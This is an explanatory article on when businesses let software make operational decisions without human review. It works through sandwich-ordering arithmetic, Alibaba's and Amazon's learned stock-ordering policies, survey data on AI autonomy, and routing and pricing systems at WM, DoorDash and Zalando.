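# Simulation and automated decision-making in business: when should AI make operational decisions without humans?

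## What are simulated and automated business decisions?

A business simulator is a program that predicts the results of an action, so that a manager can test a price, delivery route or factory layout before adopting it. In automated decision-making, software chooses the action, and often carries it out, where an employee used to. Companies simulated and automated decisions long before the current wave of artificial intelligence (AI), mostly using rules written by programmers. Software that learns its rules from data has let companies automate more kinds of decisions, and has made it less obvious which ones they should automate without human review.

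### Operational and strategic decisions

An operational decision is a repeated, day-to-day business choice. For example, the owner of a small shop that sells fresh sandwiches decides every evening how many to order for the next day. She does this some 300 times a year, each order commits a few tens of pounds, and a bad one leads to a day's waste or a few lost sales before she can choose again. Signing a ten-year lease on a second shop is a strategic decision. She may do it once in her life, it ties up most of her money, and she can't reverse it the next day.

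Automating frequent decisions saves labour and also gives a business more results to learn from, since it gets 300 results from 300 orders but only one from signing a lease. Roy (2026), an analyst at 451 Research, a technology research group within S&P Global Market Intelligence, describes the decisions that are safe to automate in roughly similar terms: low risk, low complexity, high volume, and usually reversible by a refund or a reassignment. Her examples include ordering stock from a demand forecast, approving expense claims below a set amount and adding servers when traffic rises. She rules out full automation for strategic choices and for any decision that affects a person's rights, livelihood or health. The last exclusion can apply even to decisions that look safe to automate, because turning down one loan application is a small, routine matter for the bank but may not be for the applicant.

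Frequency, size and reversibility don't always go together. Delayed flights are ordinary events for Mercury, a company that ships temperature-controlled medical goods. Yet its chief executive, Josh Medow, told the trade publication TechTarget that he doesn't expect to let AI handle one by itself in the near future, because fixing a Boston-to-London shipment can mean finding another carrier, weighing the customer's options, updating the customs broker and warning the recipient. Even when each automated decision is small, like a single sandwich order, choosing the rule that places all 300 orders is a rarer and more important decision.

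### The parts of a decision system

Suppose the owner wants software to work out the sandwich order. The software needs till records, the day of the week, the weather and past deliveries. But till records only show sales, so on days when the shop sold out they can understate how many sandwiches customers wanted.

From the data the software makes a forecast. Say it gives a 30% chance that customers will want 10 sandwiches tomorrow, a 40% chance of 12 and a 30% chance of 15. A simulator then works out what each possible order would lead to. The shop pays £2 for a sandwich and sells it for £5, and anything unsold goes in the bin, so for this product the simulator is just arithmetic:

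| Order | Profit if customers want 10 | Profit if they want 12 | Profit if they want 15 | Average, weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £30 | £30 | £30 | £30.00 |
| 12 | £26 | £36 | £36 | £33.00 |
| 15 | £20 | £30 | £45 | £31.50 |

To choose among the rows, the software needs an objective, which is the quantity to maximise. If the objective is expected profit, the best order is 12. But the owner may think that a customer who finds the shelf empty is less likely to come back. If she counts each such customer as a £2 loss, the expected value of ordering 12 falls to £31.20 while that of ordering 15 stays at £31.50, so the best order becomes 15. Only the objective has changed, not the data or the forecast. If she had left out this loss, the software would have kept ordering 12 and reporting good profits.

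A policy is the rule that turns the current state of the business into an action. It can be a simple rule such as "order 12 on weekdays and 15 on Saturdays", or a neural network, a large adjustable formula that turns hundreds of measurements into a number. The last part is execution, the connection that sends the order to the supplier. Without it, the rest of the system can only make suggestions.

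### Two ways to choose an action

The sandwich calculation is an example of forecast-then-optimise, which means predicting the outcome of each possible action and then choosing the action with the best predicted result. A shop could set prices the same way, by forecasting sales at £4.50, £5 and £5.50 and picking the price with the highest predicted profit. An advantage of this method is that people can check the two steps separately. If the orders look wrong, the owner can compare the forecast with what customers bought, and if the forecast was fine, the fault lies in the costs or the objective. The method gets harder to use when today's action changes tomorrow's choices. Milk keeps for a week, and the dairy may deliver two days after the order, so Monday's order affects what is on the shelf on Thursday and so what the owner should order then. The number of possible sequences of orders grows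 very fast as the owner plans more days ahead.

One answer to that difficulty is reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error, rewarding actions that lead to better results. For the milk, the state might be the number of cartons on the shelf, the number on their way and the day of the week; the action is today's order, and the reward is the day's profit. The training program runs the policy through a simulated year, adds up the rewards, and adjusts the policy so that orders which led to higher totals become more likely. It repeats this many thousands of times. In symbols, it searches for the policy that maximizes the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, where r_t is the reward on day t and T is the last day. Because the sum covers the whole period, the policy can learn to accept a low profit on Monday in return for a high one on Thursday. Training usually takes place in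 a simulator, because training with a real dairy would mean placing thousands of bad orders. The Chinese online retailer Alibaba trained its stock-ordering system in a simulator.

The quality of a policy trained this way is limited by how accurately the simulated customers represent real ones. The difference between its performance in the simulator and in the real business is called the simulation gap. Companies can measure a new policy's real effect with an A/B test, a live trial that randomly assigns products or customers to the old or new method and compares the results.

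### Simulators, digital twins and AI agents

A digital twin simulates one particular factory, network or product and is kept up to date by live data from the real thing. The sandwich simulator is more general, since it would suit any shop with the same prices. If a fridge in the shop breaks down at noon, a digital twin of the shop has less cold storage from then on, whereas an ordinary simulator still includes a working fridge until somebody edits it. Essentia Organic Mattress has something close to a digital twin for its purchasing. Its founder, Jack Dell'Accio, told TechTarget that every sale, purchase order and change in freight costs feeds into the company's projections in real time, and that he has stopped overbuying raw materials as a result.

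An AI agent is a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that uses tools such as email, payments and databases to pursue a goal over many steps. Unlike a simulator, which only predicts, an agent acts, and may do so without explicitly predicting the results. An agent asked to keep the shop stocked with sandwiches might read the supplier's emails, notice a price rise, ask a competing supplier for a quote and place an order there. It could also use a simulator as one of its tools. An agent can do much more than an ordering policy, which only outputs a number, and experimenters have put agents in charge of entire shops.

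### Four arrangements of authority

Whatever the software consists of, the company still has to settle how much it may do without asking. There are four basic arrangements:

1. The system advises. The software displays "12", and the owner phones the supplier with whatever number she likes.
2. It acts after approval. The software fills in the order and waits, and nothing goes to the supplier until she presses a button.
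3. It acts within limits and refers exceptions to a person. The software sends any order between 8 and 16 on its own and asks her about anything outside that range.
4. It runs unattended. The software sends every order. She may have set a spending cap, and she may look over the week's results on Sunday, but no order waits for her.

Unattended operation can also have limits, but no case goes to a person before the action takes effect. An order above the cap either fails or is reduced to the cap.

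Human review means that a person checks a proposed action and can change or stop it before it takes effect. If the reviewer replaces the system's choice with their own, this is called an override. Requiring approval can lead to little actual review, since someone who has approved 200 sensible orders may approve the next one without looking. This tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias. David Vallejo of SAP, which sells supply-chain software, told TechTarget that people involved in high-stakes supply decisions already do more approving than hands-on intervention, and that businesses can let many lower-impact decisions run "lights out".

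None of this depends on whether the company uses simulation. Dell'Accio's projections inform purchasing, and a company can build an elaborate digital twin and still leave every decision to a manager. Conversely, a program that pays any expense claim under £50 without human approval simulates nothing. Simulation and delegation also fail in different ways. A bad simulator misleads whoever relies on it, human or machine, while too much delegation lets through mistakes from any source, including a mistyped price.

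### How far businesses automate decisions in 2026

Surveys give a rough idea of how common these arrangements are, although almost every surveyor has asked a different question. Roy reports that in 451 Research's 2026 survey of AI use, the most common approach was a mix of human and AI involvement in which the AI only informs the decision. About 46% of organisations used AI for decision optimisation, meaning software that looks for the best action given a goal and constraints, and 22% had a deployment that runs with minimal or no routine human involvement. That description covers both systems that act within limits and systems that run unattended. Roy's article gives neither the sample size nor the wording of the questions. It also reports that 36% of enterprises automate financial transactions end to end, which is hard to reconcile with the 22% figure unless the two questions differed in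 scope or went to different groups.

The same survey's results for energy companies come with clearer definitions. According to S&P Global (2026), utilities and oil and gas firms scoped about a quarter of the AI projects they had funded in the past year as fully autonomous, meaning that the "target state" was for AI to execute actions without human intervention. They planned for another 25% to act under predefined conditions or rules. These figures describe plans, many of which fail. Respondents classed 34% of AI projects as terminated and 37% as successfully deployed. Energy firms also lean towards automation more than firms in other industries do.

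The evidence that most closely matches the four arrangements comes from two regulators with no product to sell, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Their survey for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) covered banks, insurers and other financial firms, 105 of which answered the detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of those firms used agents for decision support, 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules, 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions, and 2% had agents that start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement. The shares overlap because one firm can have several kinds of agent. Two percent of 105 is about two firms, and Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the results describe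 the participants, not the whole sector. The figures also cover only agents, so they would not include a bank's older card-fraud software, which may block payments without anyone approving each block.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found some automated decision-making in 55% of AI use cases and fully autonomous decision-making in 2%. Comparing this 2% with the later survey's 2% doesn't show whether autonomy has grown, because the earlier survey counted use cases and the later one counted firms with agents.

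IBM, which sells AI systems, and EY, which sells advice on AI, have published higher figures. In IBM's *CEOs are Reshaping C-suite Roles for the AI Era* (2026), 2,000 chief executives and equivalent leaders, surveyed between February and April, estimated that AI makes 25% of operational decisions without human intervention. The figure is based on their estimates rather than a count of decisions, and the question covered only decisions "where consistency and guardrails can be codified", so it excluded those that are hard to reduce to rules. EY and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 senior leaders in July and August for *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026). Of their organisations, 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions and 21% let them initiate financial transactions. In the British regulators' survey, by contrast, no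 more than 9% of firms used agents, or planned to within the coming year, for sensitive activities such as initiating payments or executing trades. Part of the difference must come from the samples, because EY surveyed only organisations that already use agents, across 17 sectors, most of them presumably less tightly regulated than British finance.

HFS Research's *Humans at the Helm of AI* usefully sorts each respondent into a single level of AI use. HFS surveyed 505 executives at very large companies in partnership with Altimetrik, a seller of AI services. 23% used AI mostly for insights or recommendations, 31% for defined tasks with human oversight, 19% in workflows where people and software share control, and 20% with partial autonomy in select processes. Only 7% reported high autonomy in critical workflows. The levels don't exactly match the four arrangements, since "oversight" might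 mean approving each action or reading a report afterwards. Still, the small share reporting high autonomy is more consistent with the regulators' result than with EY's.

In the 2026 figures, giving advice is the most common role for AI by a wide margin. Acting within set rules is also common, but broad autonomy is rare wherever the survey question is strict. Limited trust may be part of the reason. Fortune (2025) reported that in a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders, 6% fully trusted agents to run core business processes on their own. The survey's sponsors, Workato and Amazon Web Services, both sell such systems. Roy found that 17% of enterprises fully trusted the predictions of their own AI, down from a quarter in 2023.

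Executives nonetheless expect to hand over much more. IBM's respondents expected the 25% to reach 48% by 2030. IT-Online reported on a survey of 469 chief executives and other senior leaders by the advisory firm Gartner. In it, 54% said their automation was limited to specific tasks, and only 13% expected that still to be true at the end of 2028. *The Mills Review*, which the FCA published in July 2026, describes financial firms as already moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

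## How does a program learn to order stock in a simulation?

Alibaba owns the stock of over 100,000 products sold on its shopping platform Tmall and keeps them in about 20 main warehouses. Each of the more than one million combinations of product and warehouse needs an ordering decision every few days. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) explains how the company trained a single policy to make all of these decisions. Some of the researchers work at Alibaba, so they are reporting on their own system, but they describe it in enough detail to follow it from the arithmetic to the results.

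The goods resemble the sandwich shop's milk: they keep, and they arrive some days after the order, typically five or seven at Alibaba.

### Counting stock and its costs

The simulator rests on one equation, which updates the stock of a product from one day to the next:

I(t+1) = max(I(t) − d(t), 0) + a(t+1)

Here I(t) is the stock on the morning of day t, d(t) is demand (the number of units customers want that day), and a(t+1) is the next morning's delivery. The "max" keeps stock from falling below zero. When customers want more than the warehouse has, the extra sales are lost.

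Suppose a warehouse has 40 units on Monday morning and 30 more due on Tuesday morning. The policy orders another 50 on Monday, which take three days to arrive. If customers want 25, 20, 35 and 30 units on the four days, the equation gives:

| Day | Morning stock | Demand | Sold | Missed sales | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 40 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 15 |
| Tuesday | 45 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 25 |
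| Wednesday | 25 | 35 | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| Thursday | 50 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 20 |

Too little stock costs sales, and too much ties up money and space. The textbook way to combine the two is to add up, over all days,

b × max(d(t) − I(t), 0) + h × max(I(t) − d(t), 0)

where b is the cost of one missed sale and h is the cost of keeping one unit overnight. With b = 0.9 and h = 0.1, which Xie and colleagues use in their experiments on artificial data, the ten missed sales above cost 9 and the 60 leftover units cost 6, so the total is 15.

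For goods that don't keep, the best order is the smallest one that covers demand with a probability of at least b/(b + h). A missed sandwich sale costs £3 in profit (b) and an unsold sandwich costs £2 (h), so the ratio is 3/5, or 60%. An order of 10 covers demand with a probability of 30% and an order of 12 with 70%, so the best order is 12, as before. Counting each disappointed customer as a further £2 loss raises b to £5 and the ratio to 71%, and the best order becomes 15. Nobody has an equally short formula for goods that keep, arrive days later and whose buyers don't wait when stock runs out, so Alibaba trains a policy instead.

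In practice, Alibaba tracks two other measures instead of b and h, because missed sales are hard to price and the company can't directly observe how many there were. The stockout rate is the share of days on which demand uses up all the stock. Turnover time is the average stock left at the end of the day divided by average daily sales, which is roughly how many days a unit stays in stock before it sells. In the table, the product runs out on one day in four, a stockout rate of 25%, and turnover time is 15 ÷ 25 = 0.6 days.

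A policy can always improve the stockout rate by worsening turnover time, or vice versa, so Alibaba has to decide how to weigh one against the other. In the version that Xie and colleagues published, one percentage point of stockout rate counts as much as about two days of turnover time. Like the £2 for a disappointed sandwich customer, this weighting is a business judgement that training data can't supply.

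### Replaying past demand

The simulator also needs each day's demand, which Alibaba takes from its own sales history. The simulator replays 90 days of a product's past demand, lets the policy place its own orders, and applies the stock equation day by day. If the policy orders 80 units on a day when Alibaba ordered 20, the simulator can still calculate what would have happened.

This only works if the size of the order doesn't affect what customers want. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022), which describes a similar simulator built at Amazon, states this assumption explicitly. It is reasonable for most products but not perfect. When one brand of coffee sells out, some buyers switch to another, and their purchases appear in the history as ordinary demand for the second brand. The assumption would fail for prices, because a price change is meant to change demand.

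The larger difficulty is that Alibaba's sales records, like the sandwich shop's, understate demand on sold-out days. If the simulator used Wednesday's 25 sales as that day's demand, the policy would learn that 25 units were enough. Alibaba therefore infers demand from the time stock ran out. In the simplest version, a product that sold 25 units and ran out halfway through the day would have sold about 50 over the whole day.

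Amazon used page views to estimate demand when a product was out of stock. If 2% of people who view a product buy it when it is available, and 500 people view the page while it is out of stock, the simulator adds 10 units to that period's recorded sales. In symbols, inferred demand = observed sales + C × V, where C is the usual share of viewers who buy and V is the number of views while the product was unavailable. The estimate would be too high if the same customer viewed the page repeatedly.

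How much can errors of this kind matter? Madeka and colleagues proved a bound on the difference between a policy's average reward in the replayed history and its true expected reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference is no larger than

T × R × (ε + √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n))

where T is the number of periods, R is the range between the best and worst possible reward in one period, N is the number of candidate policies, n is the number of products, and ε measures the average error in the inferred data. The bound assumes that products are independent of each other. The square root shrinks as the retailer adds products, and four times as many products halve it. But ε stays where it is. A retailer with millions of products can almost eliminate bad luck in the sample and still train its policy on demand figures that are systematically wrong.

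### Why Alibaba built in a "base stock" rule

An unconstrained neural network could take in everything Alibaba knows about a product and output an order quantity. Early in training, it makes elementary mistakes. It may order 50 units because demand looks strong, even though the warehouse is full. It may also order another 50 at the next review because the first 50 haven't arrived.

Stock managers have long avoided both mistakes with a base stock rule, which sets a target for total stock and orders whatever is missing:

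order = max(target − stock on hand − stock on the way, 0)

If the target is 120 units and the warehouse has 40 on hand and 30 on the way, it orders 120 − 40 − 30 = 50 units, as on Monday in the example above. If it had 100 on hand and 30 on the way, the total of 130 would already be over the target, so it would order nothing.

Alibaba's network sets a target, and the formula turns that target into an order. The network uses 190 numbers describing the product and its situation, such as its category, supplier, delivery time, recent sales and upcoming promotions. The target must also be a weighted sum of five quantities: short-term and long-term past demand, short-term and long-term forecast demand, and a constant. The network chooses the weights. This lets one network handle both a product that sells 10 units a week and one that sells 10,000, because similar weights produce very different targets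 when demand differs.

The network can still learn a more complicated rule under either constraint, because the target may itself depend on the stock. The constraints change how a badly trained network behaves. A network that has learnt almost nothing and always outputs a target of 120 is a crude but usable ordering policy, whereas an unconstrained network that always outputs an order of 50 will keep filling the warehouse when sales slow down. The base stock form also keeps simulated stock within a narrower range, so the training program visits the same situations more often and learns from them faster.

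The training itself uses two networks. One is the policy. The other estimates Q(s, a), the total future loss after taking action a in state s. The training program adjusts the second network so that

Q(s, a) ≈ loss now + lowest Q available in the next state

and then adjusts the policy towards actions with a lower estimated loss. Because an order placed on Monday has no effect until it arrives, Alibaba charges it only with the losses between its own arrival and the arrival of the next order. In the table, Wednesday's ten missed sales don't count against Monday's order, which couldn't have prevented them.

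Methods like this are sensitive to their settings, such as how large each adjustment is. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes earlier work in which reinforcement learning matched good conventional rules on classic stock problems only after extensive tuning, and often did worse than specialised rules. At Alibaba one training run takes about 24 hours, so trying hundreds of settings isn't practical. Xie and colleagues gave each version ten training runs on 50,000 product histories from July to September 2024, and tested it on 5,000 histories from February to April 2025. Without the two constraints, the policy's stockout rate was 10.1 percentage points higher and its turnover time was 6.1 days longer than with them. More tuning would probably have narrowed the gap, as they acknowledge, but ten runs is realistic for a company that aims to retrain every month and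 a half.

### What happened in Alibaba's warehouses

Those results come from replayed history. Alibaba has published three comparisons from live use, and the measured gain varies a great deal between them.

In July 2024 Alibaba tried the policy on 10% of its imported products. Compared with the change in the other 90% over the same period, turnover time fell by 9.53 days and the stockout rate by 0.83 percentage points. This comparison, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affects all imported products equally, such as a slow month. But Alibaba had picked products with stock problems and plenty of room for improvement, not a random 10%.

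That choice makes regression to the mean a serious possibility. When a measurement fluctuates and somebody selects the worst cases, those cases tend to improve afterwards whatever anyone does. *Combined bias suppression in single-arm therapy studies* describes the same effect in medicine, where patients tend to join a study when their symptoms are at their worst. In an imaginary stock-control example, 100 products have turnover times that fluctuate around 40 days. A manager selects the ten worst, which currently average 50 days, so the other 90 average 38.9. A month later all have drifted back to 40. The selected products have improved by 10 days and the others have worsened by 1.1, so a difference-in-differences calculation shows an 11.1-day benefit from the new policy even though it had no effect. In a warehouse, this drift happens because almost any ordering rule, including the old one,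 will stop ordering an overstocked product until the surplus sells.

How much of the 9.53 days arose this way depends on how long the products had been performing poorly. If they had been overstocked for a year under the old system, most of the gain may have come from the new policy. Alibaba could have settled the question by choosing twice as many problem products and randomly assigning half of them to the new policy. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* recommends similar precautions for pain trials, including repeated measurements before treatment and random assignment within groups of similar severity.

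In April 2025 Alibaba extended the policy to all imported products and 87% of domestic ones. That left too few products without it for the same kind of comparison, so the company used the actual delivery delays to simulate what its previous system would have done that month. Compared with this simulation, turnover time under the policy was about one day shorter for imported products and two days shorter for domestic ones, with no distinguishable difference in stockout rate. The reduction was largest for the best-selling domestic products, at about four days, and was only 0.6 days for the slowest sellers.

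The April figures cover nearly the whole range, so selection is much less of a problem. However, they compare a real outcome with a simulated one, so any error in the simulator shows up as a gain or a loss. For instance, if inferred demand on sold-out days is too low, the simulated old system sells too little and holds too much stock, which makes the new policy look better. Simulating the new policy over the same month would help check whether the simulator reproduces the policy's real results.

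Even a one- or two-day gain is worth money at this scale. Assuming average stock worth 5 billion yuan, Alibaba estimates that it now holds 350 million yuan less, which releases that cash once and saves about 13.3 million yuan a year in the cost of capital. Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers teaches, converts these figures to about $50 million and $1.8 million. The yearly saving leaves out any savings on storage and unsellable goods, as well as the cost of building and running the system.

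The third comparison sets July and August 2025 against the same months of 2024. Turnover time for imported products was 20% shorter in 2025, and stockouts were not noticeably worse. Alibaba chose these months because they contain no major sales events, but suppliers, products and customers can all change in a year. Xie and colleagues present the result only as reassurance that the policy stays stable through retraining. By October 2025 the policy covered every combination of product and warehouse, more than a million in total.

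The gain shrank from nine and a half days to one or two partly because the pilot's products had more surplus stock to lose, and probably partly because of regression to the mean. The size of a gain also depends on the system being replaced. For imported products, Alibaba already used either a forecast-then-optimise method with an intensive search for the best order or an earlier reinforcement-learning system. For domestic products, it used a quicker and cruder search because there were so many of them, and the new policy brought a larger gain there.

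A field test at JD.com, another large Chinese retailer, shows a similar effect within a single dataset. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ORPR*, report on 331 snack products that JD.com's managers chose for a new ordering policy in September 2025. Compared with similar products under the old system, these products had a turnover time 5.27 days shorter and were in stock 2.29 percentage points more of the time. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the two groups a year earlier, the gains fell to 4.07 days and 0.47 points. They call the first comparison an A/B test, although the products were not assigned at random.

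The managers had favoured products with a high "automation rate", meaning that staff usually carried out the system's orders unchanged. Alibaba's full coverage, by contrast, means only that the policy computes an order for every product. Those orders may go out automatically, or a buyer may adjust some of them first.

### Amazon's randomised trial

The best-designed live test of a learned ordering policy is an older one from Amazon. Madeka and colleagues randomly divided 10,000 products between their new policy and the company's existing system for 26 weeks. Under the new policy, Amazon held 12% less stock, plus or minus 6 points, and revenue did not differ significantly. Random assignment rules out the selection problem in Alibaba's pilot, and both groups consisted of real products, so the result doesn't depend on a simulator's accuracy.

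Amazon trained its policy differently. In the four-day example, 20 units were left over on Thursday, so one more unit in Monday's order would have added 0.1 to the loss. If customers had wanted 60 units on Thursday, one more unit would have reduced the loss by 0.9. Every step of the simulator is simple arithmetic like this, so software can calculate how a slight change in any order would affect the total, and from that, how a slight change in any number inside the network would affect it. This method, called training by gradients, repeatedly moves all of the network's numbers a little in the direction that improves the total. It doesn't need a second network to estimate future losses. Amazon's version maximised cash flow, which is sales revenue minus the cost of purchases.

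Before the trial, Madeka and colleagues simulated each policy on 19 weeks of historical data and scored it against an imaginary buyer with perfect knowledge of the future, who got 100. The standard rule, close to what Amazon was using, scored 65, and the neural network scored 79. Adding a simple correction for delivery times raised the standard rule's score to 74, almost two thirds of the way to the network's. The live trial compared the network only with the existing system, so it can't show how much of the 12% a simple correction would have achieved.

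Amazon's researchers also warned that their simulator left things out. For example, suppliers in the simulator always delivered the full quantity ordered. If real suppliers often deliver less, a policy that orders too much in the simulator may do better in reality than one that orders exactly the right amount there, because it keeps more stock in reserve.

Amazon's network chose the order quantity directly, while Alibaba's method set a target stock level. Amazon avoided such base stock rules because they are known to fall short of the best possible policy when sold-out products lose sales and delivery times vary. This objection is weaker against Alibaba's version, in which the target changes with the circumstances. In Alibaba's own tests on past data, Amazon's method did clearly better when neither had any built-in structure. With the best structure for each, Alibaba's method did better by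 the equivalent of about a day and a half of turnover time. Amazon has since moved towards built-in structure too. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) builds known features of good ordering rules into the training of the network.

### Planning routes for waste lorries and meal couriers

The question of how much of a simulated gain survives in practice also applies to routing software. WM, the largest recycler in North America, sends lorries to collect and empty large waste containers at building sites and other businesses, some 22,000 jobs a day. More than 150 planners used to arrange the routes by hand, which took four to five hours a day at each site. *Dynamic Route Optimization and Automation of Industrial Routes at WM* (Pillutla, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the software that replaced this manual planning.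 It searches for a good plan without using a trained policy. It starts with a random assignment of jobs to lorries, then repeatedly removes some jobs, reassigns them, and keeps the best plan found so far. It calculates how long each plan would take from expected driving, loading and waiting times, which act as its simulator.

At 25 pilot sites, the software's plans fitted in 10.3% more jobs per hour than the planners' did. The software's plans also followed all the rules, while the manual plans often exceeded the maximum route time or missed customers' time windows. Yet in 2024, with the rollout almost complete by the third quarter, WM's actual efficiency in this business rose by only 1.24% over the previous year. WM values that gain at about $11 million.

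The first percentage compares one plan with another at selected sites, while the second compares two years of real work across the whole business, including months before some sites had the software. WM, however, explains the difference by saying that drivers never fully achieve the planned efficiency. Some call in sick, landfills have queues, parked cars block containers, and drivers can take months to get used to new routes. Two earlier attempts at routing software had failed at WM, partly because staff didn't trust the routes or believe that anyone could drive them. For the third, the company involved planners in the design and explained the algorithm to them.

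The American delivery company DoorDash tested a more modest change more rigorously. Its existing software assigns meal orders to couriers, balancing fast delivery against "batching", in which one courier carries several orders. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation*, Wu, Hou and Xie (2026) left that software in place and trained a small network to adjust the balance. The network picks one of five multipliers between 0.8 and 1.2 for the importance of speed at each restaurant or shop, about every 20 seconds. As at Alibaba, the network works inside a conventional formula, so even a poor choice leads to a feasible assignment.

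DoorDash trained this policy on real deliveries. For two periods of about two days each, it let the system choose multipliers partly or wholly at random in 0.5% of its regions and recorded the results. This was practical because the multipliers were limited to between 0.8 and 1.2, and a random choice in that range does far less damage than a random stock order. The company then switched about 4,000 regions at random between the old and new methods every two hours for two weeks. The new method cut couriers' active time per delivery by 1.3 seconds out of 1,163 and raised the share of batched orders by half a percentage point, from about 47.5%. Delivery times showed no significant change.

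A saving of 0.1% in courier time is small even for this field. *A Two-armed Bandit Framework for A/B Testing* (2025) reports that new dispatch methods on ride-sharing platforms usually bring improvements of 0.5% to 2%. Effects this small are hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between weeks or cities, and a year-over-year comparison like WM's can't reliably separate them from everything else that changed.

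## How does a retailer's pricing algorithm choose a price?

Pricing software has to predict sales at discounts the shop didn't offer. If a shoe sold 40 pairs last week at 10% off, nobody knows how many it would have sold at 30% off. A retailer therefore can't test prices by replaying past demand, the way Alibaba tests stock orders.

Zalando, one of Europe's largest online fashion retailers, has about 600,000 products on sale at any time. For most of the year, an older system sets its discounts weekly. But sales campaigns such as Black Friday take up about 35% of the year and last six days on average, and demand during them can jump from one day to the next. Staff used to set campaign discounts using slow model runs, manual analysis and rules of thumb, aiming mainly for a target average discount. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (Birr, Huelden and colleagues, 2026) describes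 the system that replaced this process. Everyone who wrote the paper worked at Zalando while the company developed the system.

### One shoe at two discounts

The system is a case of forecast-then-optimise. Suppose Zalando has 80 pairs of a shoe with a full price of €120, including 20% sales tax, and must choose between 10% and 30% off for a week-long campaign. With invented numbers, the calculation goes like this:

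1. Forecast demand at each discount. The forecasting model predicts that customers will order 40 pairs at 10% off and 100 pairs at 30% off.
2. Cap the forecast by the stock. Zalando has only 80 pairs, so expected sales are 40 or 80.
3. Take off returns and tax. Customers send half the shoes back, so they keep 20 pairs or 40. A pair brings in €90 before tax at 10% off and €70 at 30% off, which makes revenue €1,800 or €2,800.
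4. Subtract costs. Delivery and the handling of returns cost €5 per pair sold, so €200 or €400. The price Zalando paid for the shoes doesn't come into it, presumably because the company has already spent that money whichever discount it picks.
5. Add the profit expected from selling later. Including the returned shoes, Zalando will still have 60 pairs or 40. If each earns €50 later on, they are worth €3,000 or €2,000.

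| | 10% off | 30% off |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue now | €1,800 | €2,800 |
| Profit now | €1,600 | €2,400 |
| Profit expected later | €3,000 | €2,000 |
| Long-term profit | €4,600 | €4,400 |

In symbols, d is the discount, s the capped sales, P the full price, r the share of goods that customers return, C the cost per pair sold, M the stock, and g the later profit per unsold pair:

revenue(d) = (1 − r) × (1 − d) × P × s / (1 + tax rate)

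long-term profit(d) = revenue(d) − C × s + (M − (1 − r) × s) × g

The system then picks the discount with the highest value of

long-term profit(d) + α × revenue(d)

where α is a weight that Zalando's staff choose. With α = 0 only long-term profit counts, and 10% off wins by €200. With α = 0.1 it still wins, by €4,780 to €4,680. With α = 0.3 the deeper discount wins, by €5,240 to €5,140. The switch comes at 0.2, because the 30% discount gives up €200 of long-term profit for €1,000 of extra revenue. So α is the amount of long-term profit that the company will sacrifice for one more euro of revenue today. A retailer might accept such a trade to attract customers or to meet a revenue target it has announced to shareholders.

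The choice depends just as much on the €50 that each unsold pair is expected to earn later. If that figure is only €35, long-term profit is €3,700 at 10% off and €3,800 at 30% off, so the algorithm chooses the deeper discount even with α = 0. To get this figure, Zalando takes its older weekly system's estimate of a product's profit over the next 26 weeks and divides it equally among the units, although the sixtieth leftover pair is probably harder to sell than the first.

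The system also treats every product separately, so it ignores any sales that a discount on one white trainer takes from a similar one. Birr and colleagues acknowledge this simplification, which lets Zalando spread the work over many computers and price the whole range in minutes instead of hours.

### Why past prices mislead

The rest of the example depends on step 1, which has to correctly forecast how many more people will buy because of the discount.

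Sales records are a poor guide to how price affects sales, because shops tend to discount what isn't selling. Suppose a shop sells 100 pairs of winter boots a week at full price in November. By February it would sell only 30 pairs a week at that price, so it takes 30% off and sells 45. The discount has raised sales by half, but a program that compared only prices and sales would link it to a 55% fall, from 100 pairs to 45.

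Zalando's forecasting model can't make the crudest form of this mistake, because Zalando has constrained it so that a deeper discount never lowers the forecast. It could still underestimate the effect of a discount, though. The model consists of many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before. It also uses the date and the product's recent sales, stock and page views, which help it compare sales under similar conditions. But some reasons for a discount aren't in the data. *How does online shopping affect offline price sensitivity?* (2025) points out that retailers may base promotions on local demand, stock or competition that the analyst can't see. Its solution is to use wholesale costs, which affect the shelf price but depend on contracts with manufacturers.

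Another group at Zalando, Schultz, Stephan and colleagues (2023), tried double machine learning in *Causal Forecasting for Pricing*. They trained one model to predict a product's sales without knowing the coming discount, and a second to predict the discount the company would normally give. A third model then learned how much sales exceeded their prediction when the discount was deeper than predicted. For the boots, the first two models might predict 45 sales and a 30% discount in a February week. If the shop happens to give 40% and sells 54 pairs, the nine extra sales are evidence of the effect of the extra ten percentage points.

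From many such cases the third model estimates the price elasticity, the percentage change in demand for a 1% change in price. The forecast for any other discount is then

predicted sales × ((1 − d) / (1 − predicted discount))^elasticity

With an elasticity of −1.2, this gives 54 pairs at 40% off and about 29 at full price, close to the true 30. The method works as long as the unexpected part of the discount is unrelated to demand. If the shop chose 40% because a rival was clearing its own boots, the estimate will be wrong. Schultz and colleagues don't assume this condition holds at Zalando, and they judge the method by its forecasts.

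The researchers tested the models on Cyber Week, the late-November sales week when discounts are far deeper than usual. They removed past Cyber Weeks from the training data and asked each model to forecast one. The causal model's error was about a quarter lower than an ordinary forecasting model's in 2020 and 2022, and about the same in 2019. When they put the earlier Cyber Weeks back, the ordinary model did better in all three years. So a causal estimate is most useful when a company starts setting prices in a new way, as it does when it installs a pricing algorithm.

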